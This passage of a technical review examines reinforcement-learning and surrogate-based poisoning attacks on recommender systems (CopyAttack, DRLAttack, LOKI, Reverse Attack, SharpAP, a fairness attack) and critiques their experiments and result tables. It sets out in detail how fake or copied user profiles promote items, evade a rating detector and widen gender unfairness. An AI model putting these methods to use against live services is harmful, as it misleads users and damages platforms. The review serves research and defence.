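KGAttack's advantage over PoisonRec also depends on its settings. The average MovieLens film has 27 neighbours one step away in the graph, 298 two steps away and 1,597 three steps away. KGAttack scored 0.672 when the item pool extended to two steps, but only 0.514 with three, compared with PoisonRec's 0.610. Another setting controls how often the policy chooses its own anchor item rather than using the target. Across the five values that Chen and colleagues tried, the MovieLens score ranged from 0.534 to 0.660, and two values scored below PoisonRec. An experimenter can rerun the attack for each setting and keep the best, but on a live service each comparison would need more fake profiles, which would change the system before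 the next comparison.

Chen and colleagues also attacked two recommenders that retrained on the fake data, NeuMF (a neural version of matrix factorisation) and KGCN (which uses a knowledge graph). KGAttack beat nearly all the baselines on both. Adding a knowledge graph to simpler attacks helped considerably on KGCN, as one would expect, since the attacker and the recommender then use the same links between items.

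### Copying real profiles from another site

Fake profiles built item by item may not look like those of real people. *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Ma and colleagues, 2020) proposed copying real people's histories from another site. Two film services, for example, share many films, so a history from one makes sense on the other. The attacker needs the other site's user data, which a competitor might have.

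The attacker groups the other site's users by taste, using vectors from matrix factorisation, and then chooses whom to copy with a tree of policy networks. With 93,702 users from the film site Flixster and a tree of depth three, the attacker makes three choices, each among about 46 branches. It picks the first profile at random. After that, a recurrent network summarises the profiles already injected, so the policy can choose one that complements them.

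A second policy network sets how much of the chosen history to keep around the target item, from 10 to 100 percent in steps of ten. The kept part is continuous because related items tend to sit close together. For example, people who watch the last season of a series have usually watched the earlier ones shortly before. A continuous stretch preserves these related items and looks natural. The attacker then injects the shortened profile and uses the reward from the spy accounts to train both networks.

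In the later CopyAttack+ experiments, Fan and colleagues promoted 50 items with fewer than ten interactions each, using at most 30 fake profiles. The main target was again PinSage without retraining. The table gives HR@20, with the average number of items per profile in brackets.

| | MovieLens-10M, copied from Flixster | MovieLens-20M, copied from Netflix | Book-Crossing, copied from Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
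| No attack | 0.038 | 0.046 | 0.178 |
| Random profiles | 0.039 (46) | 0.047 (124) | 0.186 (3) |
| Random profiles with the target, whole | 0.117 (1,350) | 0.058 (593) | 0.237 (11) |
| Random profiles with the target, cut to 70% | 0.177 (818) | 0.101 (321) | 0.224 (6) |
| Learned item by item, modelled on PoisonRec | 0.049 (100) | 0.117 (100) | 0.190 (10) |
| CopyAttack without trimming | 0.086 (1,280) | 0.066 (496) | 0.274 (11) |
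| CopyAttack | 0.260 (695) | 0.270 (255) | 0.293 (11) |
| CopyAttack+ | 0.292 (683) | 0.284 (249) | 0.329 (11) |

CopyAttack's budget of 30 profiles equaled only 0.16 percent of the users in the first data set, but each profile had 695 items on average, compared with 23 interactions for an average user there. Together the profiles added about 21,000 interactions, nearly 5 percent of the data. Their histories are probably so long because people who have watched an obscure film tend to have watched many others. Although the copied histories are real, they would look very unusual on the target site, and Fan and colleagues didn't test whether a detector would catch them.

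The difference in length also makes the comparison with item-by-item profiles unfair on the film data. The comparison is fairer on the book data, where both kinds of profile have about ten items, and CopyAttack still scores higher, at 0.293 to 0.190. Even copied profiles chosen at random from those that contain the target reach 0.237. On this evidence, copying helps, though some of the benefit may come from having the target in every profile.

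Getting the target item into the top five was much harder. On MovieLens-10M, CopyAttack raised HR@5 only from 0.022 to 0.042. Randomly chosen profiles that contained the target item, cut to 40 percent of their length, tripled HR@20 but lowered HR@5 from 0.022 to 0.009, so an attacker who measured only HR@20 would have missed the drop in HR@5. CopyAttack+ worked better for items already among the most popular 30 percent than for obscure ones.

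In CopyAttack+, the attacker also practises on a surrogate, a matrix factorisation model trained by the attacker on the other site's data. In the stronger version, the attacker adds the surrogate's reward, multiplied by a constant, to the target's reward in each round. This raised HR@20 by 12, 5 and 12 percent over CopyAttack. Because the surrogate has already trained on the original histories, the attacker adds or drops about 1 percent of their items before injecting the histories into the surrogate. Without this change, CopyAttack+ scored 0.254 on the Netflix pair, below CopyAttack.

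### Rewarding rank as well as hits

The researchers behind DRLAttack split its Q-network's estimate for each possible next item in two:

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} A(s,a')$$

V(s) is the value of the partial profile, and A(s, a) is the advantage of item *a* over the alternatives. The formula subtracts the average advantage from A(s, a). If a partial profile has a value of 5 and three possible items have advantages of 2, 0 and −2, the average advantage is 0 and the Q values are 7, 5 and 3. If a later reward shows that the profile as a whole is worth more than expected, changing V corrects all three Q values at once. The attacker also stores past choices and retrains most often on those whose outcomes it predicted least accurately.

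To narrow the choice, the attacker looks for items that users tend to click or rate much as they do the target. It mixes these with ordinary items, partly to make the profiles less conspicuous. The attacker needs real users' interaction data to find the similar items, and also uses the data to model its spy accounts, so what *DRLAttack* calls black-box is grey-box by the definition used here.

The black-box version has 30 spy accounts. Half imitate active users and half inactive ones, where "active" means an average rating of at least 3 or, on data without ratings, an above-average number of interactions. Its reward combines hits with rank:

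$$R = \sum_{i} \left( h_i + K - pos_i \right)$$

Here $h_i$ is 1 if the target appears in spy account *i*'s top K and 0 otherwise. The position $pos_i$ counts from 0 and equals K if the target is missing. With K = 10, the reward from each account is 11 points for first place, 2 for tenth and 0 if the target is absent. Moving the target from tenth to first place on one account gains 9 points, more than the 8 gained by entering four other lists in tenth place. The reward reflects the target's position within the list, but the attacker can't tell whether a missing target ranks 11th or 5,000th.

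The other change is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that takes the items chosen so far as input. The researchers tested the attack with and without each change on BPR, a recommender that learns to rank items a user has clicked above items they haven't. The table gives HR@10 when there are 1 percent and 10 percent as many fake users as real ones. The best simple baseline mixes the target item with similar and random items and doesn't learn.

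| | MovieLens-100K, 1% / 10% | MovieLens-1M, 1% / 10% | Last.fm, 1% / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best simple baseline | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.03 / 0.12 |
| Hits-only reward, no LSTM | 0.05 / 0.15 | 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.09 / 0.20 |
| Hits and rank, no LSTM | 0.06 / 0.12 | 0.05 / 0.13 | 0.08 / 0.19 |
| Full DRLAttack | 0.16 / 0.37 | 0.08 / 0.27 | 0.18 / 0.44 |

On MovieLens-100K, DRLAttack reached 0.16 with 1 percent fake users, while the best simple baseline reached 0.07 with 10 percent. On MovieLens-1M, the same comparison is nearly a tie, with 0.08 for DRLAttack and 0.07 for the baseline. One percent of the users in MovieLens-100K is about nine accounts, which excludes the 30 spy accounts. Counting both, DRLAttack used about 39 accounts, still far fewer than the baseline's 94.

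Adding rank to the reward alone made no consistent difference and lowered the score on Last.fm. Almost all of the improvement appeared when the researchers added the LSTM. They credit its memory for sequences, but BPR ignores the order of interactions. Another possible explanation is that the LSTM made the fake profiles more varied. By the end of training, the attacker chooses at random only 1 percent of the time, so about three quarters of 30-item profiles would contain no random choice. Without the LSTM, the fake accounts would mostly repeat one profile. The LSTM takes in a list of numbers describing the account, so its choices could differ between accounts.

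All the scores in the table come from 100 users, 50 active and 50 inactive, whose histories the researchers fabricated. A score of 0.16 corresponds to 16 users. If the users respond independently, the difference between 0.16 and 0.07 is only about twice its standard error, although most gaps at equal budgets are larger. The white-box experiments used real users, and DRLAttack scored only 0.009, or about six of 637 people, on MovieLens-100K with 1 percent fake users.

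The two sets of scores aren't comparable, because the simple baseline, which uses no feedback, also scored ten times as high on the constructed users (0.03 against 0.003). They therefore don't show that the attack works better with less information. The choice of users may also explain why the attack with 50 spy accounts worked best when half of the accounts were active and half inactive, which is the same mix as among the constructed users.

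The researchers then added a detector based on a measure called rating deviation from mean agreement:

$$\text{RDMA}_u = \frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{i \in I_u}\frac{|r_{ui} - \bar r_i|}{c_i}$$

For each item that user *u* has rated, the detector divides the absolute difference between the user's rating and the item's average by the item's number of ratings, $c_i$. It then averages the results over those items. A rating two stars above average adds 0.4 to the sum if the item has five ratings, but only 0.004 if it has 500. The measure is therefore raised mostly by unusual ratings of items with few ratings, which a promotion attack on such an item produces.

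| Spy accounts | MovieLens-100K, without / with detector | MovieLens-1M, without / with detector |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 / 0.07 | 0.08 / 0.07 |
| 30 | 0.19 / 0.18 | 0.20 / 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.29 / 0.11 | 0.24 / 0.19 |
| 70 | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.27 / 0.14 |

With 30 fake profiles and no detector, using more spy accounts clearly helped the attack, presumably because they gave a less noisy reward. With 70 spy accounts, the detector cut the hit ratio by half or more. The researchers suggest that feedback from many accounts leads to more generic profiles, which are easier to detect, but the drop in hit ratio did not grow steadily with the number of accounts. On MovieLens-100K the drop was largest at 50 accounts, and on MovieLens-1M it was smaller at 50 than at 30.

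The MovieLens-1M scores without the detector are also identical to the main experiment's scores for 1, 3, 5 and 10 percent fake users. Four exact matches between such different tests are unlikely, so one of the rows is probably a copying error. In the white-box tests, which used real users and NeuMF, the detector lowered DRLAttack's score with 10 percent fake users from 0.020 to 0.014 on MovieLens-100K and from 0.017 to 0.010 on MovieLens-1M. This suggests a simple rating check weakens the attack but doesn't stop it.

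### Learned choices against random ones

One would measure the gain from learning by comparing a learned choice with a random choice from the same pool, at the same budget. The KGAttack experiments come close to this comparison. In one variant, the policy always uses the target item as its anchor, so it picks only from that item's neighbourhood in the knowledge graph. The "random related items" baseline draws from nearly the same neighbourhood. The learned choice scored 0.554 against the baseline's 0.398 on MovieLens, 0.940 against 0.862 on Book-Crossing and 0.442 against 0.282 on Last.FM.

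That is fairly good evidence of learning gain, and the result includes the poorly chosen profiles from early in training. KGAttack injects its 75 profiles in 25 rounds of three, updates the policy after each round, and leaves the early profiles in place. Still, 25 rewards are very little data for training several neural networks. Even an untrained network selects some items more often than others and would repeat them across profiles, which might promote the target better than spreading the selections evenly. Training a policy on shuffled rewards would show how much the feedback contributed, but Chen and colleagues don't report such a test.

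CopyAttack's results are mixed. When the attacker copied whole histories, learning whom to copy did worse on MovieLens-10M than choosing at random among users whose histories included the target item (0.086 against 0.117). Learning did slightly better on MovieLens-20M and clearly better on the book data. The large gains on film data appeared only when the policy could also shorten the profiles. The policy may have learned mainly how much of each profile to keep, since random profiles cut to 70 percent also did better than whole ones on the film data.

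Fan and colleagues also varied the number of injected profiles up to 42. The fixed rules improved at first and then levelled off, while CopyAttack kept improving, which they attribute to the growing number of rewards. Fake profiles accumulate under the fixed rules too, so learning is the more likely explanation. The item-by-item attacker at first didn't help the promotion or even hurt it, and it also stopped improving at large budgets. *Towards Robust Recommendation* lists low data efficiency and unstable learning as general weaknesses of reinforcement learning attacks, and this attacker seems to have had both.

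DRLAttack has the largest advantage over its simple baseline, but its budget probably excludes most of the fake profiles used for learning. The attacker repeatedly adds new profiles to the original training data, retrains the recommender and observes the result. It refreshes one of its networks only once every 100 episodes, which suggests hundreds of trials before the final attack. The "1 percent fake users" would then count only the profiles in the final attack, whereas a live attacker would also have had to inject the profiles from the earlier trials.

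None of these three experiments compares an early policy with a late one on identical copies of the recommender. That test would be easy to run, since the researchers control the recommender and can restore it. They also don't report how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Fixed data and retraining on demand

In all these experiments, the real users' records stay as they were before the attack. No real user sees the promoted film, watches it and rates it, so new ratings cannot amplify the attack. When an attack depends on page views, as PoisonRec does, experimenters using recorded data have no visitors to count and have to calculate the views from recommendation lists. The calculated views lack the day-to-day noise of a real count and don't reflect how people actually respond to the item.

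The experimenter also decides when the recommender retrains. Fan and colleagues tested CopyAttack+ on NeuMF with retraining and again found that it beat the other attacks, but they call this kind of attack "infeasible in practice" because an outsider doesn't know when the system updates. The attacker can therefore credit the wrong profiles for a change in the recommendations. If it injects new profiles every day and checks the lists each evening, but the service retrains only every second night, half of the readings come from a model that hasn't changed since the day before, and each change reflects two days' injections. The policy would still learn something from such rewards, but more slowly than in the experiments.

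The experiments measure the hit ratio while all the fake profiles are in place, but not after later updates. Recorded data such as MovieLens would be enough to test for a residual effect, because it includes the time of each rating. An experimenter could train on the earlier ratings, carry out the attack, and then add the later ratings in order without injecting more fake profiles. Comparing the target's rank with its rank in an unattacked copy after each retraining would show how quickly the promotion fades. This test would still miss amplification, because the people who gave the later ratings never saw the manipulated lists.

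## Experiments in which the attacker practises on a substitute

In the earlier example of 1,000 rounds of feedback with daily updates, learning from the target takes almost three years. By then the catalogue, the users and perhaps the algorithm would have changed. At 50 new fake profiles a round, the attacker would also use up 50,000 accounts before the policy was ready, most of them on profiles chosen while the policy was still poor.

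An attacker that practises on a surrogate doesn't have to wait for the target to update, because it can retrain the surrogate at will. Its failed trials also never reach the target. In *Model-Agnostic Poisoning Attacks on Recommender Systems via PPO*, Agate, Lo Re and colleagues (2025) gave their attacker 1.5 million practice steps. If each step had needed its own update of a real service, training would have taken about 4,100 years with daily updates, or 28 years with updates every ten minutes. The difficulty is that fake profiles that work on the surrogate may not transfer to the target.

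### Practising on several recommenders at once

*Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* describes LOKI, an attack that learns only from surrogates. The attacker doesn't know the target's algorithm or when the target retrains, but has every user's full activity history, so the setting is grey-box by the definition used here.

1. The attacker trains several different recommenders on the real users' records.
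2. It sorts the items into groups. One group holds the target items and another holds items that the users it wants to reach have already chosen. A clustering algorithm divides the rest into groups of similar items.
3. A deep Q-network picks a group for each click of a fake profile, and the attacker draws a random item from that group.
4. The attacker estimates how much the new clicks would raise the target items' scores in each local recommender. The weighted average of these estimates is the reward.
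5. The attacker updates the Q-network from stored trials and repeats. When training ends, it injects the profiles into the real target.

Choosing groups instead of items makes exploration much easier. The policy can learn that it helps to alternate target items with items the chosen users already like, without testing thousands of items one by one. The reward is also more informative than a hit ratio, because a target item's score can rise while the item is still far below the top K. But a higher score doesn't guarantee a higher rank, because the same fake clicks may raise other items' scores too.

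Using several recommenders should discourage the policy from exploiting a peculiarity of one. To produce a single list, the ensemble ranks items by a weighted vote:

$$\text{score}(i) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \cdot \text{rank}_m(i)$$

Here M is the number of recommenders and $w_m$ is the weight of the *m*-th. With two equally weighted recommenders, an item that ranks 1st in one and 9th in the other scores −5, so it ranks below an item that is 4th in both, which scores −4. The attacker could in principle tune the weights until the ensemble's lists resembled the target's, but the researchers set the weights in the reward by hand.

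### Estimating an injection's effect without retraining

Retraining several recommenders after every trial would still be slow, so LOKI estimates the outcome with an influence function. This is a formula from statistics for how a fitted model would change if one training record counted slightly more. Adding one record to a data set of N records is roughly the same as increasing its weight from zero to 1/N. The estimated change in a real user's score *f* for the target item is

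$$\Delta f \approx -\frac{1}{N}\, \nabla_\theta f^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

The last factor, the gradient of the loss on the new record *z*, gives the direction in which the record pushes the parameters. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying by its inverse gives the change in the parameters, which is small for those that existing data already constrain tightly. The first gradient converts this into a change in the score.

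The estimate is close for a single fake record but too high for many similar ones, because the formula treats each record as a small change to a fixed model. As a toy case, suppose the target item has a single number *q*, and 99 real users with a taste of 1 have never clicked it, which the system counts as zeros. With a penalty of λ = 1, *q* starts at 0. If one fake user with a taste of 1 clicks the item, the formula predicts that *q* will rise to 0.0100, and retraining gives 0.0099. For 100 such users, the estimates add up to 1.0, but retraining gives only 0.5.

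LOKI may well operate outside the range where the estimate is accurate. Its main test used about 670 fake accounts to promote 20 items. If each account clicked just one target, each target would get about 34 fake clicks, in a data set where the average item has 12 real ones. The policy can still learn from estimates of the wrong size if they rank the candidate profiles correctly.

The Hessian is also very large. With 64 numbers for each user and item, a model of LOKI's test data would have 2.2 million parameters, and its Hessian would have nearly five trillion entries. LOKI approximates only the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient, so it never has to write out the full matrix. Agate and colleagues still consider the calculation too computationally demanding for recurrent networks and transformers, which many sequence recommenders use.

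### How well LOKI transferred

The paper's experiments cover one data set and two recommenders, although its abstract mentions two data sets and four recommenders. The data, from Amazon's beauty category, contain 22,363 users, 12,101 items and 146,031 purchases and reviews. The attacker promoted 20 items to 20 chosen users, using fake accounts that numbered 3 percent of the real users and took 15 actions each. The two target recommenders were a matrix factorisation model and FPMC, which also models which items tend to follow one another.

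Against FPMC, the target items reached the top ten for 5.5 percent of the chosen users. Across both recommenders, the researchers report an increase of more than eight times over the best simple baseline. They attribute the larger advantage on FPMC to that recommender's ability to pick up the sequences LOKI constructs.

This comparison favours LOKI because neither baseline used any information about the 20 chosen users. One baseline mixed the targets with random items and the other paired them with popular items, whereas LOKI had a group of items that those users had already picked. A baseline that used a fixed rule to pair the targets with items from that group would have shown how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

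It's also unclear how different the surrogates were from the target. The researchers describe a leave-one-out procedure, in which the attacker doesn't know which recommender is the target, but they also say that the ensemble combined "all the methods". If the ensemble included the target's own algorithm, the attacker partly practised on a copy of the target.

The longer journal version, *LOKI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), does cover several data sets and four target recommenders, and again finds that LOKI beats existing methods.

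### Practising on another site's data

Agate and colleagues designed an attacker that trains its surrogate, a simple matrix factorisation model, on data from a similar site, much as CopyAttack+ does, whereas LOKI's attacker needs the target's own records. They used film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix.

The attack copies and edits real users' histories. To narrow the choice, it first trains a neural network to represent each user as a vector, placing users who share a target item close together and users with nothing in common far apart. The attacker keeps the cluster that contains the target item's users and adds nearby users. Unlike CopyAttack+, this method can therefore use the histories of people who never interacted with the target item. A policy trained with PPO then picks a history and adds or removes items or changes ratings. Its reward is the percentage change in the surrogate's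 hit ratio.

With fake profiles equal to 3 percent of users, the attack raised HR@10 on NeuMF to about 0.25, compared with 0.095 for a baseline that linked the targets to popular items and 0.02 for one that injected random profiles. Each added profile helped less as the total rose to 5 percent of users. The attack also beat both baselines on BPR.

Agate and colleagues conclude that the attack works regardless of the target's model. Their evidence is fairly weak, because NeuMF has a matrix factorisation part and BPR usually trains a matrix factorisation model, so both targets are closely related to the surrogate. They also didn't compare the attack with CopyAttack. Nor did they test the selection of users without the learned policy, so most of the improvement could come from choosing good histories to copy.

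The paper is inconsistent about feedback. It describes a final phase in which the attacker watches the target's recommendations and keeps updating its policy, but it attributes the reported results to policies "learned solely through surrogate interaction". If the latter is correct, the experiments test only how well a policy learned on the surrogate transfers to the target.

### Building a surrogate from the target's own lists

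An attacker who has no user data can still learn from the target's responses by reading its recommendations. The attacker doesn't have to wait for an update, because this only involves studying the system as it already is.

In *Reverse Attack*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) built surrogates in this way for four live services: Amazon, Airbnb, NetEase Music and MovieLens. On sites that show similar items beside each item, they followed the recommendations from page to page. On MovieLens, which recommends according to a user's ratings, they rated films and recorded the resulting lists. At their rate of four requests a minute, reading 50,000 pages takes about nine days.

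The surrogate gives each item a list of numbers and places recommended items near the item they appeared with. A basic version of its training loss is

$$\left[\, m + d(i,j)^2 - d(i,k)^2 \,\right]_+$$

where *j* appeared beside item *i*, *k* did not, *d* is the distance between two items, *m* is a safety margin, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. Suppose *m* is 1 and the squared distance from *i* to *j* is 0.5. If *k* is at a squared distance of 2, the loss is zero. If *k* is at 0.8, the loss is 0.7, so training pulls *j* closer and pushes *k* away. The full version also uses the order of the list and any ratings.

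The surrogate reproduced 97 percent of Airbnb's top-ten recommendations for Manhattan, where the sample covered a quarter of the listings. For Amazon as a whole, it reproduced 74 percent of the top ten and 50 percent of the top 20. The test items came from the collected sample, so these figures probably measure largely how well the surrogate memorized its training lists.

Agreement at the top of a list is also weak evidence of agreement further down. On a MovieLens data set, the surrogate reproduced 92 percent of the top-ten recommendations of a BPR recommender. But when Zhang and colleagues compared the two models' similarity scores for each pair of items, the correlation was only about 0.6. The surrogate has the least information about items outside the visible lists, and an obscure target item starts outside nearly all of them.

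The attacker calculates how the items would have to move in the surrogate for the target items to appear in many recommendation lists. It then works out which pairs of items would need to occur together more often, and builds fake profiles from those pairs and some popular items. The method doesn't use reinforcement learning or the target system's response to the injection.

For ethical reasons, Zhang and colleagues attacked only recommenders that they had trained on public data. Their hit ratio is the average share of top-ten places that target items occupy, so it isn't comparable with HR@K elsewhere. The table gives results in percent on Amazon's digital music data, with 1 and 5 fake users for every 100 real ones. ALS, SVD and BPR are three ways of training a matrix factorisation model. SGLD is a white-box gradient attack, in which the attacker knows the algorithm and all the data.

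| | ALS, 1% / 5% | SVD, 1% / 5% | BPR, 1% / 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon (targets plus popular items) | 1.3 / 20.0 | 1.1 / 19.9 | 1.3 / 20.3 |
| Reverse Attack | 4.3 / 35.9 | 5.2 / 43.3 | 4.0 / 44.6 |
| SGLD (white-box) | 7.7 / 47.8 | 10.1 / 49.6 | 8.7 / 47.3 |

Reverse Attack achieved about half of the white-box result with 1 percent fake users, and 75 to 94 percent of it with 5 percent fake users. Lack of knowledge therefore mattered most when the attacker had few accounts. Both attacks clearly beat the popular-item recipe.

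### Copying a recommender that reads sequences

In *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) copied recommenders that predict a user's next item from the order of earlier ones. The attacker starts a made-up history with a random item, asks the target for recommendations, adds one of them to the history and asks again. It then trains the surrogate to return the same lists as the target for these histories.

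Earlier methods trained the surrogate only on which of two items should rank higher. This method also gives the item in place *j* a value of $0.97^{\,j-1}$ and converts the values into probabilities that the surrogate is trained to match. With the settings used, the first item's probability is about 1.6 times the tenth's. For each of three target models, the table shows how many of the target's top-ten items were also in the surrogate's top ten.

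| | NARM | SASRec | BERT4Rec |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 76% | 72% | 63% |
| Steam (video games) | 76% | 78% | 72% |
| Amazon Beauty | 47% | 43% | 36% |

The copies were much worse on the beauty data, where the average history has only nine items. Online shops often have data this sparse. The copies also appear to have had the same architecture as their targets. A real attacker wouldn't know the target's architecture, so agreement could be lower in practice.

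Zhang and colleagues report attack success rates of 0.93 to 0.98, but their attack adds items to existing users' histories instead of creating fake profiles. This is closer to profile pollution than to the poisoning discussed here, so those rates are weak evidence of how well fake accounts would work. The attacker also needs historical logs to find items that plausibly go together. Once the surrogate is complete, the attacker can make limited use of the target's feedback by checking the finished sequence and making small corrections.

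### Rewards that an outsider couldn't observe

A surrogate also lets the attacker pursue goals that the target's visible responses don't reveal. Page views and spy accounts show whether an item is gaining exposure, but they don't show whether recommendations are less accurate for women than for men. Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, trained an attacker to widen this gap. They define unfairness as

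$$\left| \frac{1}{|G_1|}\sum_{u\in G_1} F(u) - \frac{1}{|G_2|}\sum_{u\in G_2} F(u) \right|$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two groups of users and F(u) is the accuracy of user *u*'s recommendations.

The decision process is almost the same as in PoisonRec, and the attacker trains its policy with PPO. A second policy chooses the gender recorded for each fake account, since a recommender that tries to be fair may use this information. The attacker also feeds the graph of real and fake interactions into the policy, so each choice can account for how the new click would connect users and items. At regular intervals, the attacker retrains a BPR surrogate on the combined data and uses the measured unfairness as the reward. The surrogate's training loss includes a penalty for unfairness, in case the target's does too.

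The table gives the gap in F1 (a measure that combines precision and recall), multiplied by 100. Each cell shows the gap before the attack, after the better of two gradient-based baselines, and after the reinforcement learning attack.

| Data and target | Ordinary training | Fairness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, NCF | 0.08 / 0.17 / 0.23 | 0.08 / 0.18 / 0.20 |
| MovieLens, LightGCN | 0.32 / 0.34 / 0.43 | 0.30 / 0.32 / 0.36 |
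| Last.fm, NCF | 2.00 / 2.58 / 2.71 | 1.64 / 1.61 / 1.96 |
| Last.fm, LightGCN | 2.31 / 1.90 / 2.61 | 0.93 / 0.54 / 2.49 |

The attack increased the gap in all eight cases, although the surrogate differed from both targets. Most of the changes were small. On MovieLens the gap never grew by more than 0.15 points, even where it nearly tripled. Such differences could be due to chance, because Wang and Ge give no measure of variation between runs. The clearest change was on Last.fm with a fairness-aware LightGCN. The attack on Last.fm had a large budget of 60 fake users, compared with 587 real ones, and 18,000 fake interactions, equal to 11 percent of the real data.

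Wang and Ge also tested an attacker who had only part of each user's history. Against NCF on Last.fm, the attack was already fairly strong with 30 percent of the interactions and generally improved with more. However, 20 fake profiles worked better than larger numbers, possibly because the additional profiles fitted the surrogate more closely without helping on the target.

### Why attacks transfer poorly

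Xie and colleagues argue that this kind of overfitting to the surrogate is the main obstacle to transfer. They found that an existing attack, RevAdv, raised the hit ratio about twice as much on its surrogate as on some other models. Their own attacker uses gradients instead of reinforcement learning, but any attacker that practises on a substitute has the same problem.

Their remedy, Sharpness-Aware Poisoning (SharpAP), makes the practice harder. Each time the attacker has trained the surrogate, it shifts the parameters a short distance in the direction that hurts the attack most. It then improves the fake profiles against this shifted model:

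$$\min_{D_f}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L_{atk}(\theta^* + \delta)$$

Here θ* is the surrogate trained on the real and fake data, δ is the shift and ε its maximum length. The extra step takes about as much computing as one more gradient calculation.

The justification is a bound on the attack loss for a target with parameters $\theta_v$ within a distance ε of the surrogate's:

$$L_{atk}(\theta_v) \le L_{atk}(\theta^*) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla L_{atk}(\theta^*)\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\epsilon^2$$

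The constant β limits how quickly the gradient can change. Suppose ε is 0.1 and β is 10, so the last term is 0.05. One set of fake profiles has a loss of 1.0 on the surrogate and a gradient of length 2, which gives a bound of 1.25. Another has a loss of 1.1 and a gradient of length 0.5, which gives a bound of 1.20. The second set does worse on the surrogate but has the better guarantee on the target.

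The bound assumes that the two models' parameters are close together, which is doubtful. In matrix factorisation, reversing the sign of every user's and every item's numbers moves the parameters a long way but leaves all predictions unchanged, so two models can make identical recommendations with parameters that are far apart. The experiments are better evidence than the bound. This table gives HR@20, counting any of five target items, for RevAdv with and without the extra step. The surrogate was WRMF, a matrix factorisation model.

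| | MovieLens: no attack / RevAdv / with SharpAP | Gowalla: no attack / RevAdv / with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|
| WRMF (surrogate) | 0.0614 / 0.0743 / 0.0783 | 0.0119 / 0.0135 / 0.0142 |
| BPR | 0.0294 / 0.0333 / 0.0434 | 0.0145 / 0.0160 / 0.0189 |
| LightGCN | 0.0417 / 0.0491 / 0.0642 | 0.0099 / 0.0165 / 0.0213 |
| SGL | 0.0171 / 0.0196 / 0.0229 | 0.0097 / 0.0161 / 0.0193 |
| SimGCL | 0.0152 / 0.0203 / 0.0234 | 0.0110 / 0.0144 / 0.0162 |

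On MovieLens, SharpAP increased the gain over no attack from 13 to 48 percent on BPR and from 18 to 54 percent on LightGCN. On the surrogate, the gain rose only from 21 to 28 percent. Xie and colleagues added the same step to four other gradient attacks, and it raised HR@20 in all 50 comparisons across the two data sets. The figures are averages of ten runs, so the improvement looks real. But it is modest in absolute terms, since LightGCN showed at least one of the five targets to 6.4 percent of users instead of 4.9 percent.

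The Gowalla results don't fit the overfitting explanation very well. Without SharpAP, RevAdv raised the hit ratio by only 13 percent on its own surrogate, but by about two thirds on LightGCN and SGL. Both models pass information along the links between users and items, which may make them easier to poison on this data. How well an attack transfers seems to depend on how vulnerable the target is, as well as on how closely it resembles the surrogate.

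### Practice without adaptation

These attacks save different kinds of access to the target:

| | What the attacker practises on | Use of the target's responses |
|---|---|---|
| LOKI | Recommenders trained on the target's user data | None during training |
| Palermo attack | A recommender trained on another site's data | A final phase in the design, but not in the reported learning |
| Reverse Attack | A model of the target's visible lists | Before the injection only |
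| 2026 extraction attack | A copy trained on the target's answers | To build the copy, then an optional check |
| Fairness attack | A recommender trained on all or part of the target's user data | None |
| SharpAP | A recommender trained on the target's user data | None |

Practising on a substitute seems worthwhile for an attacker who already has the data, because it replaces years of waiting with computation and the profiles often work on recommenders of a different type. But four of the six attacks rely on user data from the target or a similar site to build their surrogates, and the extraction attack needs logs for its second stage. Only Reverse Attack works from public recommendations throughout, but this weakens its effect at small budgets.

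An attacker who learned only on a surrogate can't tell whether the injected profiles are working. If the operator changes the algorithm or filters out the fake accounts, the attacker will keep injecting the same kind of profiles without adjusting to the change. CopyAttack+ avoids this by combining the surrogate's reward with the target's, which seems more sensible when some feedback is available. None of the six experiments compares the same policy trained on a surrogate and trained on the target, so they don't show how much adapting to the real system improves the attack.

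An attacker that practises on a substitute does all its learning before the first injection. If it then injects profiles in several rounds and the promotion keeps growing, the growth can't come from learning on the target. It must come from accumulated profiles, real users' responses or unrelated changes in popularity.

A surrogate would also make it much easier to train for a residual effect, because the attacker could run the later updates itself instead of waiting for them. The policies in LOKI, the Palermo attack and the fairness attack instead learn from the estimated or measured immediate effect of the fake records.

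## Comparisons with simpler and newer attacks

An attacker using reinforcement learning needs rounds of feedback and computing time, and uses up fake accounts on poor early choices. An attack that follows fixed rules needs no training, and an attacker can now also ask a language model to choose the fake interactions. Most studies that compare these attacks come from researchers who designed one of them, and their own attack usually performs best. The ranking of the other attacks is better evidence because the researchers have less stake in it.

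### Re-tests of PoisonRec

PoisonRec's original scores are hard to compare with later ones because most later attacks use a different measure. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists RecNum as the measure for PoisonRec's published results and the hit ratio for most later attacks.

The 2024 survey *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems*, by Wang, Gao and colleagues, introduced ARLib, a library that makes comparison easier by running many attacks and recommenders under one protocol. The code repository, *ARLib* by Ma, Wang and Li, lists 14 attacks and a no-attack control. PoisonRec is the only attack listed that uses reinforcement learning. Only four of the attacks are black-box, so a ranking of all 14 would mix attackers with very different knowledge. The survey mentions a comparison of the 14 attacks and the control but contains no scores.

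*Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Contrastive Recommender Systems to Poisoning Attacks* (2023), by largely the same group, includes scores for PoisonRec. Contrastive recommenders learn to give two altered versions of the same user or item similar vectors, and to keep the vectors of different users and items apart. This spreads the vectors out and brings unpopular items closer to users, which also makes those items easier to promote. The group's own attack, CLeaR, which is white-box in its main form, strengthens this spreading and pushes the target items above the last item in each user's list.

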